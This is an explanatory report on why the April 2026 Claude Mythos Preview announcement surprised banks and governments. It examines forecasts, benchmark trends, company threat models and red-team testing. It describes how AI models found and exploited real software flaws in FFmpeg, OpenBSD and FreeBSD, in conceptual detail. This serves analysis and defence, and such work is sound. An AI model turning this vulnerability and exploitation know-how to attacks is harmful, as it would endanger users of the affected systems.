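# Why AI capability signals that were visible in advance still produce surprise

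## The April 2026 announcement and the puzzle it poses

Before an AI system gains an important new ability, there are usually signs that it is coming. Scores on the relevant tests rise, or a company's researchers publish partial successes. A capability signal is evidence, published in advance, that bears on whether AI systems will soon be able to do a particular thing. Such signals do not always prepare people. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code). The model was so good at breaking into software that the company decided not to put it on general sale. Within days, finance ministries and central banks held urgent meetings. Yet AI models had been getting better at this kind of work for at least a year, and much of that improvement was public.

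### Terms from security and AI testing

Mythos Preview is a frontier model. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom* (2026), a law firm's note on British financial supervision, defines frontier AI as the most advanced current general-purpose systems. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, check a proof or repair a program. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was another frontier model.

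One flaw that Mythos Preview found illustrates the basic security terms. FFmpeg is a software library that many services use to decode video. In the common H.264 format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice owns each small block of the picture. The entries in the table go up to 65,535, and the programmers used 65,535 to mean "no slice owns this block yet". Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so this normally does no harm. But someone can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so that the last slice is number 65,535. The decoder then treats a block that does not exist as a neighbour, writes outside the memory it should be using, and crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) dates the vulnerability to a 2010 rewrite of the code.

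A vulnerability is a flaw of this kind, which could let someone make software do what it should not. An exploit is the working code or input that takes advantage of it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS, compares an exploit to a crowbar. Attackers usually want more than a crash, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into an exploit. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are therefore separate abilities, and an attacker needs both, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* stresses.

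Until Anthropic reported it, the FFmpeg flaw was also a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and so have had zero days to fix. Most zero-days matter little, but a bad one in a widely used component can put millions of systems at risk overnight, as happened in 2021 with Log4j, a piece of code that other programs use to log their activity.

Anthropic's red team, which tests models by looking for the harm they could do, placed Mythos Preview in an isolated computing environment with a program's source code and asked it, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program and tested its guesses. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the team first had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting, then set separate copies to work on different files. A final copy judged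 whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

A red team chooses what to look for based on its threat model, a written account of who could cause which harm with an AI model and which abilities they would need. A simple one might concern a criminal who wants to get into a hospital's network but cannot write exploits. The testers could use a capture-the-flag task to check whether the AI model supplies the missing skill. For example, they might build a website with a deliberate flaw and hide a string of characters where only an administrator should be able to read it. A model that returns the string has broken in. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*, another law firm's explainer, describes these tasks as a way to isolate individual skills, such as spotting a bug or crafting an exploit.

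When developers release a model, they report its tests and risks in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is more than two hundred pages long and includes results on chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and the model's behavior when it works unsupervised.

### What Anthropic announced

In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in all the leading operating systems and browsers, and that the total ran into the thousands. The model found nearly all of them without human steering.

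The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it remotely. The crash required a number in the incoming message to pass two checks that looked incompatible, one that it was below one limit and one that it was above another. A value about two billion away from the expected range passed both because of how OpenBSD compared such numbers. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of the whole OpenBSD search, a thousand runs, at under $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but they note that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

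The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was in exploiting vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 had already found a set of them in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' programs, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had patched them. When the red team asked Opus 4.6 to turn these known flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. The team also ran both models against roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of what the program does next, on ten targets.

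Opus 4.6 could find flaws but seldom exploit them, while Mythos Preview could do both. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later named this ability to develop exploits as one of the primary reasons for restricting the release.

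Outsiders could check only a small part of this on the day. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities still had no patch, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that will let it prove later that it held a given document in April. The count of "thousands" is partly an extrapolation. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them; the larger figure assumes that the rest would hold up as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models, in a field where performance "was already rapidly improving".

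Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February. It chose not to sell the model generally, though its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for managing the risks of more capable models, did not require that decision, according to a footnote in the system card. This was the first system card Anthropic had written for a model it was not putting on general commercial release.

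Anthropic instead offered Project Glasswing, a programme to let defenders use the model before attackers had anything similar. It named eleven partners: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; Apple; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; Cisco, which makes network equipment; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

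### The leak and the first official reactions

The public learned of Mythos by accident twelve days before the announcement. Anthropic's blog software made uploaded files public by default, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) broke the story in *Fortune* on 26 March. One of the files was a draft post announcing the model, in which Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected a wave of models whose ability to exploit vulnerabilities would far outpace defenders' efforts. The company blamed "human error" for the leak and confirmed that it was testing a new model with a few customers.

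Three days later, on 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately warning top US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. So at least some people in government had been warned before the April announcement.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called. Many were already in Washington for an industry event, but the officials arranged this meeting at short notice. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs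 About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying it was held to make sure the bankers were aware of the risks. The Bank of Canada met Canada's big lenders that Friday.

In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury began urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre and planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within a fortnight, according to Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said in New York on 14 April that "you wake up to find" that a company has perhaps cracked cyber risk wide open, which he thought had happened the previous Friday, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). That Friday was three days after the announcement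 and two weeks after the leak. On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise.

After the initial alarm, a group of financial firms convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April to discuss Mythos and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

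### The argument that people should have moved sooner

It is tempting to read all this as negligence. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, wrote of the White House: "They were warned, but refused to believe." Others could say much the same of banks, regulators and practitioners, the people who defend or test computer systems for a living. Spelled out, the charge rests on five premises:

1. **Public:** the evidence that such a model was coming was available to anyone who looked.
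2. **Diagnostic:** the evidence distinguished a capability about to arrive from one that was not.
3. **Received:** the evidence reached the people concerned.
4. **Inaction:** those people did not move.
5. **Obligation:** they should have moved.

If all five are true, the people who scrambled in April 2026 were themselves to blame for the scramble. But any one of the five can be false while the others are true, and the right response depends on which one is false.

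Much of the evidence was public. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying at the end of 2025 that advanced AIs were, for the first time, discovering zero-days in large numbers. By IAPS's count, Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. But the most telling results came from Mythos Preview itself, and Anthropic kept them internal for six weeks. If the evidence that mattered was private, the remedy is for laboratories to disclose such results earlier.

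Accurate public evidence can still give poor warning. If a company announces record scores with every new model, another record is weak evidence of whether the next model will write browser exploits. In March 2026 Anthropic's red team wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Some readers might have concluded that models would soon learn to exploit them too, and others that exploitation was a lasting barrier. If the evidence fitted both views equally well, more evidence of the same kind would not have helped, and funding should go to better tests.

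Separately, the evidence may not have reached everyone who needed it. Anthropic privately warned top officials, but a security manager at a regional hospital gets no such briefings and has little time to read AI labs' blogs. Where the warnings didn't arrive, someone has to be given the job of delivering them in terms that a hospital or a bank can use.

An urgent meeting in April is weak evidence that nobody had acted in March. Many of the Glasswing partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of the programme, and a bank that had already sped up its patching would still send its chief executive to the Treasury if the Secretary asked. If people had been preparing, there is no negligence to correct, but there is still no decent record of who did what before the announcement.

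The last premise is more a matter of judgement than of fact. Patching is disruptive. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations running industrial equipment, cited by IAPS, only 15% applied patches monthly or more often, and nearly half named worries about downtime as a top barrier. Carrier Management (2026) reported in May that some security specialists thought even the reaction to the announcement was overblown. But much of what a warning would have called for was worth doing anyway. When the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May, they said it brought together existing messages and set no new expectations, and they singled out firms that had underinvested in the fundamentals as increasingly exposed. If waiting was nonetheless sensible given what people knew and the burden of acting, blame is irrelevant, and the useful response is to make early precautions less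 burdensome.

The answers may also differ between groups. An official whom Anthropic briefed in March had received the evidence, but a technician who maintains a small water utility's computers may not have.

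## What surprise means, and who was surprised

The news of Mythos Preview could surprise a person in three largely unrelated ways. The first is forecast surprise, where the person had thought the outcome unlikely or had predicted a number far from the actual one. The second is delayed response, which concerns conduct rather than belief. The evidence had been available for months, but the person acted on it only in April. The third is startled attention, which makes people clear their diaries and call a meeting.

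A bank's head of security might have said in January 2026 that a model able to write browser exploits would probably arrive by the summer. If her bank still needed two months to install a patch in April, she responded late to something she had expected. A colleague at another bank might have thought such a model was ten years away, but if his bank had long installed updates within a day, being so wrong did him little harm. Either of them could have spent the second week of April in emergency meetings because a chief executive had seen the news.

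Most people at most banks had presumably never thought about whether such a model would arrive, and so had not estimated how likely it was. They could not be surprised in the forecasting sense because they had made no forecast.

The charge of negligence depends on distinguishing delayed responses from wrong forecasts. Its fourth premise, that people did not act, concerns only delayed responses, so a wrong forecast from 2025 doesn't prove it.

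### Measuring forecast surprise

Surprisal is the usual measure of surprise when someone stated a probability in advance. If they gave an outcome probability p and it happened, the surprisal is −log₂(p) bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so an outcome given 50% carries 1 bit, one given 25% carries 2, and one given 1% carries about 6.6.

Even a perfect forecaster has some surprisal, so it helps to compare a forecaster's surprisal with the amount they should have expected. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance gets 0.74 bits if it happens and 1.32 bits if it doesn't, which averages 0.97 bits when weighted by their own probabilities. A result below that average is better than expected.

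When the forecast was a number, such as a test score, the error is the difference in points between the forecast and the result. When there is a steady trend, one can also calculate how many months later the trend line would have reached the new value. This shows how wrong a forecast made by extending the trend line would have been, whether or not anyone made one.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

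A survey by the website AI Digest gives an unusually good record of what interested people expected. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that it ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a representative sample. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results a year later, half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

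Respondents predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of five tests by the end of 2025. RE-Bench is scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. The other four tests are scored as percentages.

| Test | Record at the time | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
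| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |

Hacking was the worst miss of the five. The median respondent expected scores on Cybench to rise 27 points in the year, but they rose 47. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions, so the 20-point gap amounts to eight tasks. The fastest professional teams took between two minutes and almost 25 hours per task.

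Part of this miss came from a wrong baseline. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know about that result while the survey was running. Someone who expected a 27-point gain from 45% would have forecast 72%, which halves the miss.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For Cybench, 130 of these ranges were usable, and 70% of them contained the actual score of 82%. Respondents were therefore somewhat overconfident, but most of those who gave a range had considered the actual score plausible. They did much worse at forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the ranges contained it.

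The near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. OpenAI announced its o3 model in the middle of the survey, with a score of about 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was around 30 points too low, and the median after it was around 10 points too high. The median for the two groups combined was 40%.

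Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI guesses that the Cybench hacking forecasts were wrong for two main reasons. Some respondents argued from how hard the puzzles looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because such scores suggest a model could help attackers, which would bring scrutiny. This second group may have judged the models correctly but been wrong about what companies would publish.

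The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also took part. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group's staff beat the other respondents on Cybench. But several of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they had predicted too much progress. A general tendency to predict fast progress would explain these results about as well as any special insight into hacking.

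AI Digest also asked for probabilities. OpenAI was then grading the dangers of its models from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity grade would rise from low to medium during 2025. It did so within months, with a research tool called Deep Research. That outcome was 0.74 bits of surprise. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI counts that as having happened too, at 1.74 bits. Given their probabilities, respondents should have expected 0.97 bits from the first question and 0.88 from the second. The cybersecurity result was therefore slightly less surprising than they should have expected, and the weapons result was about twice as surprising.

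Epoch AI says the forecast on the weapons question missed because many respondents doubted that models could give real help to people with only basic training in biology. The figure is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI replaced its grading scheme in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues thought at the time that they would have to record the question as ambiguous.

The same crowd looks surprised on one of the two hacking answers and unsurprised on the other. If you believe that models are improving, it is easy to predict whether a coarse grade will go up a notch, but harder to predict how far a score will rise in twelve months. The surprise in April 2026 was mostly about how far and how soon models had improved.

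### Forecasts that named a date

A few people had predicted when something like Mythos Preview would arrive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a story with specific dates about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. In the story, the training that teaches OpenBrain's model to write code and browse the web in late 2025 also makes it a good hacker. In January 2027 the company decides not to release the next model, Agent-2, for the time being. In February it shows Agent-2 to American officials, who are most interested in its hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can find and exploit weaknesses at the same time. AI then rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

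Mythos Preview fits this fairly well, and it came nine or ten months early. But nobody can calculate a surprisal, because AI 2027 gives dates without probabilities. It was presented as one of many possible futures. It also contains many other claims, and a reader in 2026 will naturally notice the one that came true early. The match is also loose in places. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at engineering AI experiments, and OpenBrain holds it back partly to concentrate on its own research.

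The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also predicted that people would be startled. "AI will scare people with hacking before it scares people with bioterrorism," he wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He reasoned that models were improving fastest at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

The forecasting company FutureSearch had worked through the timelines with the *AI 2027* team before publication and found the story farfetched. After the Mythos announcement, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) called the parallels unnerving. Its author then moved his forecast from 2032 to 2031 for AI that codes better, faster and more cheaply than the best engineer at an AI company. His alarm is consistent with such a small revision, because the announcement was vivid but most of his reasons for expecting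 slow progress (research bottlenecks, commercial distractions, government friction) still held.

Ajeya Cotra had nearly the opposite experience, a forecast surprise despite close attention and ample information. She follows AI progress for a living and came third out of the 421 participants in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she forecast how far models would get in software engineering that year. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecasts felt "much too conservative".

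The measure she used comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports several groups' forecasts of this measure. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so everyone who answered could already have read about Mythos Preview. When it began, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record at forecasting) expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, the median AI expert 3.4, and the median member of the public 3.

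On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. That was already above the public's median forecast and only 24 minutes below the superforecasters' median, with more than seven months of the year left. A December forecast can't be judged wrong in May, but the superforecasters had expected the horizon to slightly more than double over the rest of the year, and a model that Anthropic had announced before they answered already accounted for most of that growth. These figures come from general software tasks, which don't test hacking specifically.

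### Seven months ahead of trend

The most useful measure of AI hacking ability is an index that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Companies run different tests on different models, and a test no longer distinguishes between models once they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single scale that gives a model more credit for doing well on harder tests.

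Most of the tests measure exploit writing. ExploitBench starts from 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It grades a model on 16 progressively harder abilities, such as reading memory it should not see, and gives full marks if the model can run code of its choice inside the browser's sandbox. ExploitGym has 898 known vulnerabilities from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of them allow an attacker to run code at all, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score.

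Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Seven months is a big jump for a single model but a modest forecasting error. A bank that had planned for this ability to arrive in late 2026 would have had the right plan, but two or three fewer quarters to carry it out.

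However, a bank could not have read the figure off a chart in March. According to Epoch AI, several of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturation, so the two models looked alike. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which separate them clearly, came out later. Some testers also had an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners had a much stronger one from April. People who said in the spring that the new model was nothing special were often reporting what they had measured.

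### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Few people who have looked closely dispute Mythos Preview's jump in exploit writing. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone hired to break into clients' systems), reports that the model took full control on 16 to 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. *Mythos*, by Semgrep, a security company that sells tools that scan code for flaws, also identifies exploit generation as the model's biggest advance.

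It is harder to tell whether the model was also a leap in finding flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A leap in ability would produce such a spike, but so would the sudden supply of free usage credits that came with Project Glasswing. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for such extensive searches.

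A fair comparison keeps the effort fixed. The crash test by Carlini and colleagues came close by giving each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. In the two mildest grades of crash, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 and Mythos Preview caused 595, slightly more than twice as many. A crash is only a sign that the model has found a place where the program breaks, but crash counts are a reasonable proxy for bug-finding ability. The number of working Firefox exploits, by contrast, rose about ninetyfold.

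There is other evidence that AI models got better at finding security flaws. According to the penetration tester's essay, Firefox's developers fixed 423 flaws in April 2026, 271 of which Mythos Preview had found. XBOW, a security company with early access, called the model substantially better than its predecessors at spotting candidate flaws, especially when it could read the source code. But the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, learned of only one minor flaw from it.

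The strongest case that AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities was not new came from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing them. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the faulty code and gave it to small, cheap models.

The first flaw was in FreeBSD, another operating system. When a message arrives over the network, one function copies the sender's credential into a space with 96 bytes left. The credential can be up to 400 bytes long, so an attacker can write up to 304 bytes past the end. All eight models detected the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time, which is tiny by current standards, and costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second flaw was the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, where a number can pass two contradictory checks. The models' results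 varied widely on this flaw. One identified the whole chain, another identified most of it, and a third classified the code as robust.

Fort's models were given the faulty function, so they didn't have to find it among the thousands of files in a large program. For OpenBSD, the prompt even told them to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw. Fort says that results from such prompts are an upper bound on what the models would manage alone, and that he gave them no tools and never let them run anything.

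A reader then suggested testing the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models on it three times each. Only one called the code safe every time, and three reported a vulnerability every time. If a model reports a vulnerability in both the broken and the repaired code, its reports are of little use to the person reading them. Fort accepted the point and argued that the system around the model has to catch such errors.

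Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) repeated the exercise with larger models and less help. Semgrep gave five models, including Opus 4.6, the whole file containing each flaw, and ran each model eight times. No run fully identified either flaw. When Semgrep provided only the flawed function, Opus 4.6 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of how it works in all eight runs, and fully identified the OpenBSD flaw in one.

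AISLE responded with a scanner that runs small models across an entire codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, without being given a hand-picked snippet. The penetration tester points out that AISLE makes no such claim for the OpenBSD flaw, which is the difficult one. A third company, Vidoc Security, did somewhat better with bigger models. Its *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes full reproductions of both flaws with GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6, but only partial results on the FFmpeg flaw.

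All three companies have something to sell, and all three knew what was there to be found, which makes any search easier. But AISLE also has a record from before the announcement, when nobody could tell it where to look. Since mid-2025 its system has found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including all 12 fixed in one security release. So existing models inside a well-built system could already find serious zero-days. Mythos Preview probably needs less help from such a system to find them and raises fewer false alarms. Epoch AI suspects that the ability to find vulnerabilities is linked here to the ability to exploit them, since a model that can write an exploit can check whether its own finding is real.

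Fort's tests provide less evidence about exploits. He asked the models how to fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes through the 304-byte gap in FreeBSD. Mythos Preview had split its attack across 15 messages. None of the small models suggested this. Some proposed other approaches that looked plausible, but neither Fort nor the models tested them. He grants that Mythos Preview may have a real advantage in this kind of invention.

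A well-informed reader therefore had less reason to be surprised by the thousands of zero-days in the announcement than by the exploits, even though the zero-days made the better headline.

### What practitioners expected, and what they did

The premise that nobody responded to the early signals is mostly false for vulnerability researchers, the practitioners closest to this work, because they had already reorganized their work around AI. The penetration tester's essay describes security firms such as Trail of Bits reporting that AI had greatly sped up their work, and many leading bug hunters complaining that their job now consisted mostly of running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some were writing about the end of human-led vulnerability research. Most of these articles appeared before the public had heard of Mythos. People who write such articles are not typical of their profession,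 however, and the essay gives no count.

Other practitioners were unsurprised because they did not believe the announcement. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, called it marketing hype and cited AISLE's tests as his main evidence. He also appears to be an adviser to AISLE, as the essay notes. Someone who thinks little has happened sees no reason to revise a forecast or to think they reacted late.

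Security managers are a much larger group, and the evidence about them is thinner. In its annual survey of security leaders, the World Economic Forum reported in January 2025 that 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than anything else in the coming year, while 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. By January 2026, 94% of respondents named AI as the most significant driver of change, and 64% of organisations had such a process.

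These people did see AI coming in a general sense, but their answer contains no date or quantity and doesn't mention exploits. A year of more convincing scam emails would have confirmed it just as well. The growth in checking AI tools addresses a different danger. It protects a company from the AI it buys but doesn't shorten the two months it takes to install a patch. The polls therefore show an expectation and some action, but they can't show whether managers had prepared for a model that turns known flaws into working attacks overnight.

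The British government's forecast was more specific. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on digital defence, published an assessment of how AI would change the cyber threat up to 2027. It judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI help with finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90%, so the surprisal when the forecast came true was at most about a third of a bit.

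The centre also thought that fully automated advanced attacks, from the first step to the last, were "unlikely" by 2027, meaning a probability of 25 to 35%. AISI has since tested models on a simulated network called Cooling Tower, where an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. Mythos Preview completed the chain in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it, according to Epoch AI. The simulation lacks the staff who would respond to alarms at a real company, so it is debatable whether this counts as such an attack. If it does, the centre's surprisal was between 1.5 and 2 bits, about the same as the AI Digest crowd's surprisal on weapons.

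Andrew Bailey's remark about waking up to find cyber risk cracked open is strange, because the British state had been publishing the gist of it for eleven months. He was plainly startled, but there is no record that the Bank of England had forecast anything different, and a central bank governor can be startled by news that a specialist would have called likely. In Washington, Axios reported that Anthropic had privately warned top officials, so they knew by 7 April what was coming, whatever they had believed in February. The bank chiefs who went to the Treasury that day left no public record of what they had expected.

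## Warnings in laboratory threat models and red-team reports

The governor of the Bank of England may not have seen the British government's forecast, even though it was on a public website. Anyone may read a public document, but it may not be findable or salient. It is findable if a person with a relevant question and an hour to spare would come across it, and salient if it reaches people who were not looking for it.

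A test result halfway through Mythos Preview's 244-page system card is public, and a vulnerability researcher who follows new models could find it in minutes. A hospital's security manager is unlikely to come across it by chance, and she probably could not search for it, because she would need to know that system cards exist, which model to look up and what the test's name means.

The negligence charge rests first on the premise that anyone who looked could have found the evidence. That premise alone isn't enough to blame people who had no reason to look. Much of the evidence came from the AI companies, which published the thresholds they were worried about, their estimates of how close their models were to them, and the results of their own attempts to make the models hack.

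### How a company builds a cyber threat model

Once a company has settled on an attacker, a harm and an ability the attacker lacks, it sets a threshold, which is the level of that ability at which it promises extra safeguards. It then picks tests that should show whether a model has reached that level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google's AI laboratory used real cyberattacks to decide which skills to test. The laboratory took more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past fifteen years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms, and split each into seven phases, from scouting the target to doing the damage. With one or two experts per case, it estimated what each phase had cost the attacker and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $400,000 goes on exploits.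 A model that does three quarters of the exploit work saves the attacker $300,000, and more people can then afford the attack. The laboratory chose four skills to test: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden.

OpenAI also worked from past incidents but defined the harm more precisely. In its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ransomware attack that closes one hospital falls far below that, so when OpenAI judged a model to be under its threshold, the hospital's security manager learned little about the hospital's risk.

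OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, either by running whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI promised to put safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and to stop developing a Critical one until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough. The Critical definition was a year old when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it describes that model fairly well. OpenAI has since concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a later model of its own.

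Anthropic's definition was similar. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies support, gives Anthropic's cyber threshold as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with the discovery of new chains of zero-day exploits as one example. But Anthropic's policy in 2025 listed this as an ability that needed more investigation, and did not set the point at which stronger safeguards became compulsory. That helps to explain why Anthropic's rules didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

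Google DeepMind's threshold is the vaguest. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

Most of these threat models describe an attacker with little skill. In Amazon's, an AI model helps someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The Anthropic engineers who had no security training and woke up to a working exploit were similar to the attacker the companies had been worrying about.

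The Forum concedes that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" have no agreed definition, so each company decides for itself when its model has reached the threshold. An outsider could learn from these documents what the companies feared, but not which test scores would mean that a model had reached that threshold.

### How close the companies thought they were

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines as flags that a model may reach the critical level before the company's next risk assessment. Until a model crosses the alert threshold, the company assumes that nothing it builds before the next round of tests will be dangerous.

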